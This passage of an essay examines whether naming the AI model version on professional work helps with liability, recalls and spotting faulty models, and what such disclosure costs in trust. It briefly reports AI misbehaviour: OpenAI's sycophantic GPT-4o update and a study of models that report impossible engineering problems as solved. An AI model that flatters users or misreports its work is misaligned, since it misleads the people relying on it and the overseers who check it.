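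The version can matter if the signer or their employer had been warned about it. Suppose WardDraft's vendor had told hospitals in March that one version often reversed the order of events, and the hospital kept using that version in April without extra checks. The patient's lawyer would want to know whether that version had drafted the patient's note, because a record naming it would count against the hospital, while a record naming a different version would help the hospital.

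The objection that naming the model lets the signer shift blame to it looks weak, as long as the signer's duty stays the same. There seems to be no experiment comparing reactions to "AI helped" and "GPT-4o helped" after an error, but the indirect evidence mostly points against the objection. In Niszczota and Conway's experiment, participants trusted a researcher less for delegating work to AI, so admitting to it may attract blame. Judge Broderick was lenient in *Perez v. Evans* partly because of the litigant's openness, not because the litigant had named a product.

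### Who pays when the software is defective

European law is about to make it easier to claim compensation from software manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if nobody was careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while older ones stay under rules from 1985. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

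Suppose a German hospital buys a new edition of WardDraft in 2027. The new edition is built on another company's model and makes the same mistake. The patient gets the blood thinner and bleeds. She can claim compensation from WardDraft's vendor if she proves that the software was defective and that the defect injured her. She doesn't need the model's name, because the vendor is also liable for defective components that it built in.

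If the model itself was defective, she can also claim from its developer. A court can order either company to pay the full amount, and the one that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from instructions the vendor gave the developer. If WardDraft fed the model summaries of summaries, as the New York tool did, the developer would have a decent defence. A record of the configuration might settle whether that defence succeeds, but the model's version would not.

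The physician's failure to catch the error doesn't reduce what either company owes the patient, and neither company can limit its liability to her by contract. She can still sue the hospital under ordinary national law. Naming the model could therefore give her another company to claim from without releasing anyone else from liability.

The vendor might argue that the directive doesn't apply. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the content of files such as e-books. The preamble also states that software can cause damage "through its execution". A false discharge summary is information, but the software produced it by running. Courts will have to decide whether to attribute the damage to the information or to the software's execution, and many claims about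 AI-written text may depend on the answer.

The directive also does not help most clients of lawyers and consultants, because it excludes purely financial losses. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Contracts and national law largely determine who bears financial losses. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

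### Where the version matters in a lawsuit

Knowing the model version could help a patient prove that the software was defective. The preamble would let a court find a product defective without examining it, if it belongs to the same "production series" as one already proven defective. If courts treated a model version as a series, a patient whose note named the version could rely on an earlier patient's victory. Her lawyer could search for such a case in the public database of relevant judgments that the European Commission has to set up. But the preamble mentions the idea in connection with products expected to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices, and a court might not extend it to a drafting tool.

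A change of model could also affect which law applies. The directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the modification. If a vendor first sold WardDraft in 2025 and replaced its model in 2027, the new rules would cover the product only if the replacement counted as substantial, for example because it created a risthat the vendor's original assessment hadn't foreseen. The patient would therefore need to know when the model changed. Under the new rules, a vendor that controlled a later update can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arrived in that update.

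She can get this information even if it isn't on her note. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the vendor can try to rebut this. The law firm Freshfields points out that the directive doesn't explain which lapses count as a failure to comply, so companies may hand over more than they have to.

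A vendor that never recorded the model version cannot disclose it. The court presumes a defect if another law required the product to keep logs and it could not, but whether a drafting tool needs such logs depends on how those other laws classify it. The hospital may have better records, but it is a third party in a lawsuit against the vendor, and the directive leaves access to third parties' evidence to national law.

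Disclosure can have a drawback for the patient. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the identity of the liable company. A note that names the product could start that period earlier than one that mentions only "AI software".

Claims based on carelessness get less help. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let claimants in such cases seek evidence about high-risk AI systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

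### How a recall works

Medicine has long used numbers to trace faulty products. A vaccine manufacturer makes doses in batches, called lots, and prints the lot number on each vial. In the United States, the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 requires whoever gives a covered vaccine to record the date, the manufacturer and the lot number. If the manufacturer discovers that a lot is too weak, it announces the number. Clinics throw away unused vials, search their records for patients who received doses from that lot, and offer them another dose.

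American and European rules similarly require most medical devices to carry a unique device identifier. The first part identifies the manufacturer and device model, and the second can give the lot, serial number or date of manufacture. Under the European rules for software, a bug fix changes only the second part, while a change to the software's original performance or to how it interprets data requires a new first part. American rules require standalone medical software to display its identifier at startup or in a menu.

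An AI model's version resembles the lot number on a vial, but it is less reliable. A provider can point an old model name to a new release, whereas changing a vial's label doesn't change its contents. Doses from the same lot should also be nearly identical, but one model version can work well in one product and badly in another with different instructions. A fault in the provider's servers may affect only some of the requests sent to the same version on the same afternoon.

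Notification is also weaker for AI models than for drugs. When a drug company recalls a batch, it tells its distributors, and they tell the clinics. When its models malfunctioned in 2025, Anthropic posted the details on a public status page, where a doctor using another company's product built on them would have been unlikely to see the notice.

Unlike a vaccine dose that has already been injected, AI text can still be inspected. A hospital can compare an old summary with the ward notes and may be able to correct it before anyone acts on it.

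### Faults at the provider

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected Claude models in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, including 16% of them in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third was a compiler bug that affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Because the faults were in the infrastructure, the models' names did not change.

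A law firm that had recorded the model and date for each piece of work could have listed the work that might have been affected, but it would have had to update the list as Anthropic named more models. Anthropic's first summary of the faults, posted on 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), named Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Anthropic added Opus 3 three days later, and its full account of 17 September also covered Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. A firm that searched only on 9 September would have missed work done with Opus 4.1, but with good records it could have repeated the search in minutes.

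The list would also have been far too long, because most requests were unaffected and Anthropic didn't publish a way to identify the affected ones. The risk depended heavily on where the customer bought access. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service. A hospital whose vendor used Bedrock would have had much less reason to recheck its notes, but it couldn't have learned that from the model version or the date.

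Saved drafts could have helped users find the corrupted output, because Anthropic's example, Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, is easy to search for. Users who received slightly worse answers because of the routing error had no such characters to search for.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update caused a fault in the model itself. It made GPT-4o in ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update reached users on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance, and admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

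Suppose a lawyer had asked ChatGPT on 26 April whether an argument was strong enough to take to court. Recording the date would have helped to identify the answer as suspect, but recording "GPT-4o" would not, because OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT under that name in about a year. If the lawyer had asked on 24 or 28 April, even the date would have left it unclear which version had answered, because only some users had the update on those days.

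The full version name would have helped a hospital rule out work that the ChatGPT update didn't affect. The discharge note in Section 1 came from the fixed version 2024-11-20, which the update didn't change. A hospital that had recorded only "GPT-4o, April 2025" might have rechecked a month of notes unnecessarily.

In one case, users could have found much of the affected work themselves. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates one Claude Code bug from 26 March to 10 April 2026. When a programmer returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the software kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug affected sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A programmer with saved, timestamped sessions could look for gaps of over an hour between those dates. Knowing the model's version would have narrowed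 that search only slightly, because many unaffected sessions used the same two models.

### From 200,000 notes to 1,580

In this invented example, a group of hospitals files 200,000 AI-drafted notes a year at a steady rate. The vendor announces that a faulty version of the model was live for 18 days. The number of notes the hospitals have to check depends on what they and the vendor recorded. The last column assumes that a clinician needs ten minutes to compare one note with the patient's record.

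| What the records show | Notes to check | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|
| Product only | 200,000 | About 33,300 |
| Product and date | About 9,860 | About 1,640 |
| Product, date and which requests were affected (16%) | About 1,580 | About 260 |

The second row is 200,000 × 18/365, and the third is 16% of that. The 16% comes from Anthropic's worst hour, so a fault that stayed at this level for 18 days would be more serious than the real one. Still, the first row amounts to roughly 20 years of one person's work, compared with six or seven weeks for the last.

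The date, which every medical note already carries, does the most to shorten the list of notes to check. The hospitals could narrow the list from 200,000 notes to 9,860 without any new disclosure, as long as the vendor told them when the fault began and ended. If every note from those 18 days came from the faulty version, writing the version on each one would not shorten the list any further.

The third row requires logs that identify individual requests. If the vendor announced only that 16% of requests were affected, the hospitals would still have 9,860 suspect notes. They could start by checking a random 100, of which about 16 should come from affected requests. If those 100 contained no more errors than usual, the hospitals might reasonably decide to check only the notes of high-risk patients.

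### When the date isn't enough

A date and the vendor's release history can therefore often replace a version name, but not always:

- The vendor may not publish a history, or may leave out changes to the model inside its product.
- Two versions may run at once. If only half of the requests during the 18 days had gone to the faulty version, recording the version on each note would have cut the list from 9,860 to about 4,930. OpenAI also tries out updates on a small number of ChatGPT users before release, so some people may get a faulty version before its official date.
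- Customers may switch on different days, depending on where their vendors buy access to the model.
- Users may choose the model themselves, or a router may choose it for them.
- The date on the finished work may not be the date of the AI's draft. A lawyer may write a brief over three weeks, and a journal may publish a paper a year after the analysis.

The problem is bigger when the warning comes from the model's developer instead of the product's vendor. Hospitals that know only the name "WardDraft" can't tell that a warning about the underlying model concerns them. They would have to ask the vendor of every AI product they use which model it ran on the dates in question. Corbet cited a similar search as a reason for naming models in Linux patches.

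A vendor that logged the model version for each request could send each hospital a list of affected notes, so the version wouldn't need to appear on the notes and the hospitals wouldn't have to search for them. But if the vendor had deleted its logs or gone out of business, the hospitals would have only their own records.

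## Can disclosures show that one model fails more than another?

Someone has to notice that a model is faulty before a hospital can search for the notes it drafted. Disclosures might also help people notice, because a high error rate in signed work that names one model could reveal a fault its developer had missed. This would require models to fail at different rates, and enough honest labels to show the difference.

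### Do different models make different mistakes?

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often, when they can't answer correctly, they give a wrong answer instead of admitting they don't know. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

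These figures cover only the questions each model did not answer correctly. Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, so it was wrong on about 5% of the total. Argon answered fewer correctly, 48%, but was wrong on only about 2%. The tendency to guess still matters to a lawyer who asks for a case supporting a weak argument, because the correct answer may be that no such case exists.

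Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Two different names in disclosures may therefore refer to nearly the same model.

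The overlap was even greater in a test on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

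Comparing models can't reveal an error they all make. If every model misreads the same Colombian statute, a court will find the mistake equally often in work from each model, and should recheck all AI-drafted work on that statute, regardless of which model was disclosed.

Model names can still be informative even though models share errors. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model answered correctly, so all the models failed on very few of them. Two models can also have very different error rates even if they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the overlap in errors because they offer only a few wrong answers, whereas two models that each invent a court case would rarely invent the same one.

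### How many works would someone have to check?

To compare two models, an investigator needs to know how many errors each model made and how much work it did, and needs labels that name the right model. Charlotin's database counts invented citations, but nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with each tool. If 50 of the cases involved one tool and 10 involved another, the first might simply have five times as many users. The investigator also has to check both models' work equally carefully. If editors check every paper that names a model they distrust and skim the others, that model will look worse.

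Even with perfect labels, it takes a lot of checking to detect a small difference. A standard formula gives the number of works to check per model:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the investigator accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that doesn't exist, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose one model makes a serious error in 2% of discharge summaries and another in 4%:

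- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.058
- (0.02 − 0.04)² = 0.0004
- n = 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,137

A hospital would have to check about 1,140 summaries from each model. At ten minutes per summary, that would take clinicians about 380 hours. The number rises steeply when errors are rarer or the models are closer together:

| Error rates of the two models | Checked works needed per model |
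|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | About 3,820 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | About 11,700 |

Missing labels raise the number of summaries each model must draft. If only 5% of summaries name the model, which is roughly the share of Linux commits that had a tag in July 2026, each model must draft about 22,700 summaries to produce 1,137 labeled ones.

Wrong labels shrink the measured difference between the models. Suppose a fifth of the labels name the wrong model, perhaps because an alias now points to a different one. Summaries labelled with the better model then have an error rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%, and those labelled with the worse model have a rate of 3.6%. The gap falls from 2 percentage points to 1.2, so the hospital needs about 3,170 labelled summaries per model to detect it. If only 5% of summaries had labels and a fifth of those were wrong,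 each model would have to draft about 63,300 summaries.

Comparing many models adds false alarms. Ten models make 45 pairs, and at a 5% threshold about two of those pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all ten models were equally good. The investigator can demand stronger evidence for each pair by dividing the threshold by 45, but that raises the number of works needed per model from about 1,140 to about 2,440.

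The hypothetical hospital group with 200,000 notes a year could reach these numbers. A single court or journal probably couldn't reach them before the provider replaced the model version. Google, for example, replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash within eight weeks.

### How selective disclosure can reverse the ranking

Collecting more labels doesn't help if people are more likely to name the model after something has gone wrong. In this invented example, two models have each drafted 1,000 briefs, and Model A is the better one:

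| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs with an invented case | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Faulty briefs that name the model | 10 | 20 |
| Sound briefs that name the model | 98 | 480 |
| Error rate among labelled briefs | 10 of 108 (9.3%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |

Model B's users label half of their briefs, whether or not the briefs contain an error, so the labelled briefs show the model's true error rate. Model A's users label only a tenth of their sound briefs, but half of the users caught citing an invented case tell the judge which model they used. In the disclosures, Model A therefore appears to fail more than twice as often as Model B, although it makes half as many errors. Collecting ten times as many briefs would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

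Real disclosures are probably selective too. Some of the New York lawyers seem to have named a tool only when they had to explain a false citation. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers which suggests that people leave out AI use they consider appropriate or normal. Routine work, where the model may do well, would then be missing from the count.

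An investigator could try to check labels against the text. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the most advanced models can identify an author, human or AI, from a single text. Such a check might expose some wrong labels, but a lawyer who thoroughly rewrites a draft may remove the traces of the model that wrote it. It would also help little when a label is missing because nobody disclosed the work.

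### How drug regulators manage without totals

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but many go unreported, and regulators often don't know exactly how many people took a drug. So they compare the reports with one another. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect, divided by the share of reports about all other drugs that mention it.

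The calculation would work for AI models as well. Suppose hospitals have reported 200 errors in Model A's work, 40 of them reversed events, and 1,800 errors in other models' work, 90 of them reversed events. Reversed events are then 20% of Model A's reported errors and 5% of the other models', so the ratio is 4. A widely used rule of thumb flags a ratio of at least 2 if it is based on at least three reports and is unlikely to be due to chance. If Model A has many users, or users who report every kind of error more readily, both the 40 and the 200 rise in proportion and the ratio stays the same.

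The ratio shows that reversed events make up an unusually large share of Model A's reported errors, but not that Model A makes more errors than other models. A model that made every kind of error twice as often as other models would have a ratio of 1 for each kind, so the ratios would not reveal its higher error rate.

Many reports of one fault can also lower the ratio for another. If hospitals sent 800 more reports about Model A, all about invented diagnoses, reversed events would make up only 40 of its 1,000 reports. The ratio would fall to 0.8, even though Model A reversed events as often as before. Publicity about a fault can raise its ratio, because people who have read about the fault are more likely to notice and report it.

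The type of work may also explain a high ratio. If hospitals use one model mainly for discharge summaries and another mainly for letters, reversed events will make up a larger share of the first model's errors. Drug regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

The method is attractive for AI mainly because it needs labels only on the faulty work. After finding an error, a hospital could look up the model version in its retained records, so it would not need to print the version on every note.

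### What labels on code have shown

Software projects have enough public labels for researchers to attempt such comparisons. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects. A pull request is a proposed code change that maintainers can merge or reject. Five coding agents produced them: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. These are tools, so the comparisons are between products, not models.

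*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from AIDev that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Maintainers accepted 77.9% of those from Codex and 61.6% of those from Devin, with the other three agents in between. Acceptance varied more by type of task than by agent, from 84.0% for routine chores to 55.4% for performance improvements. An agent that mostly did chores would therefore have a higher acceptance rate even if it were no better than the others at the same tasks.

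The researchers therefore compared the agents on one type of task at a time. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only 6 of the 64 differences were statistically significant. Five of those were in bug fixes, for which maintainers accepted 83.0% of Codex's pull requests and 45.6% of Devin's. But Devin did slightly better than Codex at writing software tests, with 64.7% of its pull requests accepted against 59.6%.

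Timing explains part of Devin's low overall acceptance rate. The data cover 32 weeks of Devin's work but only 11 to 19 weeks of each rival's. In the 11 weeks shared by all five agents, Devin's rate was 68.0%, the same as Copilot's. The researchers also could not rule out differences in who used each agent or on which projects. Maintainers may merge code that contains bugs, so acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality.

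Other researchers have ranked the same agents differently. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), which also draws on AIDev, ranks Copilot last, with 45% of its pull requests accepted. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the odds of acceptance for Claude's pull requests were about seven times as high as for Devin's and more than three times as high as for Copilot's, but not significantly higher than for Codex's. Someone using these labels to find the worst agent could therefore pick either Devin or Copilot, probably depending on which pull requests the researchers included.

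*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes a design closer to the drug regulators' method. The researchers sampled 109 rejected pull requests from each agent and 109 from human developers, then classified the reasons for rejection. These samples can show how the agents' failures differ, but not how often each agent fails.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) measured the code itself instead of relying on maintainers' decisions. They used flaw-detecting programs to check the code before and after each of 302,579 commits with labels from Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. About 89% of the flaws were maintenance problems such as unused variables, and most of the rest were bugs or security risks.

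Which agent looks worst depends on how researchers count flaws. Gemini's commits were the most likely to introduce at least one flaw (14.8%) and Copilot's the least likely (7.5%). But Claude introduced the most flaws per commit (1.95) and Devin the fewest (0.89), though Devin had the lowest acceptance rate in Pinna's study. Liu and colleagues warn that the differences may come from how developers used the tools.

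None of this would help find a faulty model version. Liu and colleagues' label "Claude" covers every version that Claude Code ran. A tool's name can even cover rival companies' models. Artificial Analysis reports that a new Copilot feature, Copilot Fusion, divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

More detailed labels allow a more useful comparison. In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, Leith (2026) used commit tags that named the Claude version to compare older and newer models. Critical flaws appeared in 24 of 233 software tests by Opus 4.5 and earlier models (10.3%), compared with 8 of 214 by Opus 4.6 and later models (3.7%). By the sample-size formula, detecting a gap that large requires about 230 tests per group, close to the number Leith had.

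The newer models probably account for some of the improvement, but developers may also have learned to give better instructions or to check the tests more carefully. The tags don't record either change. Leith asked the developers of two projects how they had worked. A maintainer of one confirmed that Claude Code had written the changes largely on its own, and the developers of the other didn't reply.

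Suitable labels were also hard to find. Leith searched for projects with more than 100 AI-written tests, tags naming version 4.6 or later, and tests written together with the code. The search produced only two main candidates.

### Testing the models directly

Artificial Analysis measured its guessing rates without disclosures. A tester who gives every model the same questions removes the differences between users, tasks and reviewers, and knows how many answers each model gave. The tester can also measure outcomes that matter in practice. For example, the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October includes coding tasks graded on whether a maintainer would merge the change.

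Direct tests can find a problem as soon as a model comes out. In its article on the release of GPT-6.2 Sol, Artificial Analysis reported that the model scored 14 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on one coding test because it was more likely to omit key facts. Disclosures would have taken much longer to reveal this, since professionals would have had to use the model, label the work and notice what was missing.

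Testers can also choose problems that are likely to expose a weakness, so a small sample may be enough to show a difference between models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) pairs each flawed engineering problem with a consistent version that a model can solve. Of the 30 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 17 that Opus 4.8 did not, and Opus 4.8 rejected one that Opus 5 did not. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 25 that Sonnet 5 did not, and there were no cases of the reverse.

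When the researchers ran the models again with the same prompts, software and reported model identifier, Sonnet 5.5 kept its lead but Opus 5 did not. Opus 5 still solved 28 of the 30 consistent problems, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the change. A version disclosure would have been identical for both runs, and a single test would have made the difference between the two Opus models seem more certain than it was.

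Configuration complicates tests as well. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared how well Claude models followed instructions, but could not attribute Opus 4.7's results to the model alone because it required a newer version of the command-line tool, which turned on a reasoning setting called adaptive thinking by default.

The main weakness of direct testing is that it finds only the failures the test covers. A general benchmark would be unlikely to include the summaries of summaries that caused errors in the New York discharge tool. Testing a model on its own also leaves out the vendor's instructions and the physician who corrects the draft. Labels on signed notes could show how often errors reach patients despite those instructions and corrections, and might reveal a kind of error nobody thought to test for.

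Once a hospital suspects a particular error, though, it should test for it instead of waiting for more labels. Suppose clinicians notice that WardDraft has begun to reverse the order of events since its model changed. The hospital could choose 200 old records in which doctors stopped and restarted a drug, where the error is easiest to make, and ask the vendor to run them through both versions with the same instructions. Clinicians could grade the summaries without knowing which version wrote them. If one version made the error in 10% of these records and the other in 20%, 200 records would probably be enough to show the difference, even if none of the original summaries had named a model.

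## What does disclosure cost, and which designs lower the cost?

Counting errors by model works only if professionals label their work honestly, and an honest label can put them at a disadvantage. In most experiments, people trusted a professional or a text less after learning that AI was involved. Hardly any of this research is about naming the specific model.

### How much trust does a disclosure cost?

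Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and disclosing AI use reduced trust in every experiment, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. It fell even among people who often used AI themselves.

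Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) traces the loss of trust to three impressions: that the person works in an unusual way, is less committed to the job, and is less genuine. Disclosing a version number wouldn't correct any of these impressions, so it probably wouldn't restore trust.

But disclosure can also raise trust, as Akpinar, Avula and colleagues found in *LLM or Human?* (2026). They showed 69 people with machine-learning expertise abstracts of research papers from before ChatGPT. Some were the originals, while a language model had edited others or written them from scratch. Half of the participants learned which kind they were reading, and the rest had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated their trust as follows:

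| Abstract | Readers who guessed | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by humans | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by humans, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The readers who guessed did no better than chance, suspecting AI in 18 of the 32 human-written abstracts. Trust in those abstracts also doubled when readers knew the source, so the benefit seems to come largely from ending suspicion rather than from approval of AI.

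The study is small, and because it asked the second group to look for AI, it compares disclosure with active suspicion. Ordinary readers may not be suspicious. A student, for example, may never have wondered how a professor grades. If more readers come to suspect AI everywhere, staying silent will protect authors less. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) provides some sign of this. Participants rated their trust in online comments at 3.69 when the label named a human author, 2.88 when it named AI and 2.71 when there was no label, though the gap between the last two could easily be due to chance.

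Disclosing AI use seems to lower patients' satisfaction only slightly. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Participants read replies to invented patient messages. The researchers varied the real author and the stated author separately, so some people read a doctor's reply labeled as AI-written. Participants rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale. But an AI disclosure lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no disclosure, regardless of who wrote the reply. Of those who saw the AI disclosure, 78% were satisfied, compared with 81% of those who saw none.

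Doctors who advertise their AI use may lose more. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for fictional family doctors who either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or never did. The statement about AI accounted for about 5% of the variation in how competent the doctor seemed and about 7% in willingness to book. But "never uses AI" may attract some patients, so the gap between disclosing AI use and saying nothing is probably smaller. Reis and colleagues expect AI use to matter less to patients who know more about the doctor. That may be why most of the Stanford patients surveyed by Shah and colleagues were happy for their clinician to use a scribe again.

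The best study of news readers, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), uses a random sample of 3,861 British adults. They all saw an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC web page. For half of them, it ended with "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but didn't change their support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation.

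### Has anyone tested the model's name?

Wang and colleagues' label is a tool disclosure, but they compared it with no label at all, so the drop could come entirely from learning that AI wrote the article. To measure what the name adds, researchers would have to show two groups the same text, labelled "AI helped to write this" for one and "GPT-4o helped to write this" for the other. No published experiment seems to have done this for any kind of professional work. Cavalier and colleagues told their scientific readers which releases of ChatGPT had drafted the replies, but for patients they varied only whether the stated author was AI, a human or nobody.

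A small effect would also be hard to detect. Suppose readers' ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, and naming the model lowers them by a further 0.05 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 6,300 readers in each group, more than Wang and colleagues had in total.

The closest evidence is about a model's country of origin. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants discussed an issue with a model after learning which country it came from. The label did not significantly change how far their views moved. But before the conversation began, they had less of what the researchers call human-like trust in the Chinese model, though their trust in how well it worked was no lower. Naming some models might therefore hurt the signer more than naming others. The European hospital in section 1 that runs Qwen3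 on its own premises sends no notes to China, but a patient who read "Qwen3" on a discharge summary might assume that it did.

Studies conflict on whether longer disclosures reduce trust more. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 34 people who read news articles in a laboratory. Readers were willing to subscribe to the fictional outlet in 50% of sessions without a disclosure, 44% with a one-line disclosure and 28% with a detailed one. Yet 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed disclosure. It described the AI's tasks, the human review and how to report errors, but did not name the model. Only three readers wanted more information, such as which model was used.

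Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports the opposite pattern. In an online experiment, a label that explained how and why a news organisation had used AI, and said that a human had checked the result, gave people more confidence in the organisation than a label that mentioned only AI. The two studies used different articles and questions, and everyone in the laboratory study read the unlabelled articles first, which may have affected their later answers. Neither study gives good reason to think that adding a version number would help or hurt.

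### Why silence can pay

An author who discloses AI use is certain to lose trust, whereas one who hides it loses trust only if someone finds out. But Ober reports that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) includes both losses in a mathematical model of online content. Viewers value labelled AI content at a fraction *f* of its quality. If the creator hid the AI and the platform detected it, they multiply that value by a second fraction, *k*. Suppose that *f* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.5:

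- An honest creator keeps 0.8 of the value.
- A silent creator keeps all of it if nobody notices, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if someone does.
- If the chance of detection is *p*, the silent creator can expect (1 − *p*) + 0.4*p* = 1 − 0.6*p*.

An author does better by staying silent when 1 − 0.6*p* is more than 0.8, which happens when the chance of detection, *p*, is below one in three. In general, the threshold is (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *kf*). Akpinar and colleagues' readers could not recognise AI text at all, so an author who worries only about readers runs little risk by staying silent. A rule that relies on honesty then puts people who disclose at a disadvantage. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty can fall on those who comply even when their work is just as good.

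Disclosing AI use may hurt people more when others don't disclose theirs. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on warnings about disputed content, in which items without a warning gained credibility when others had one. If AI labels have the same effect, a lawyer who discloses AI use makes the brief of an opponent who doesn't disclose it look better. The paper also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which an AI label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A rule that nearly everyone follows might therefore do less harm to people who disclose than a rule that many people ignore, like the Linux kernel's.

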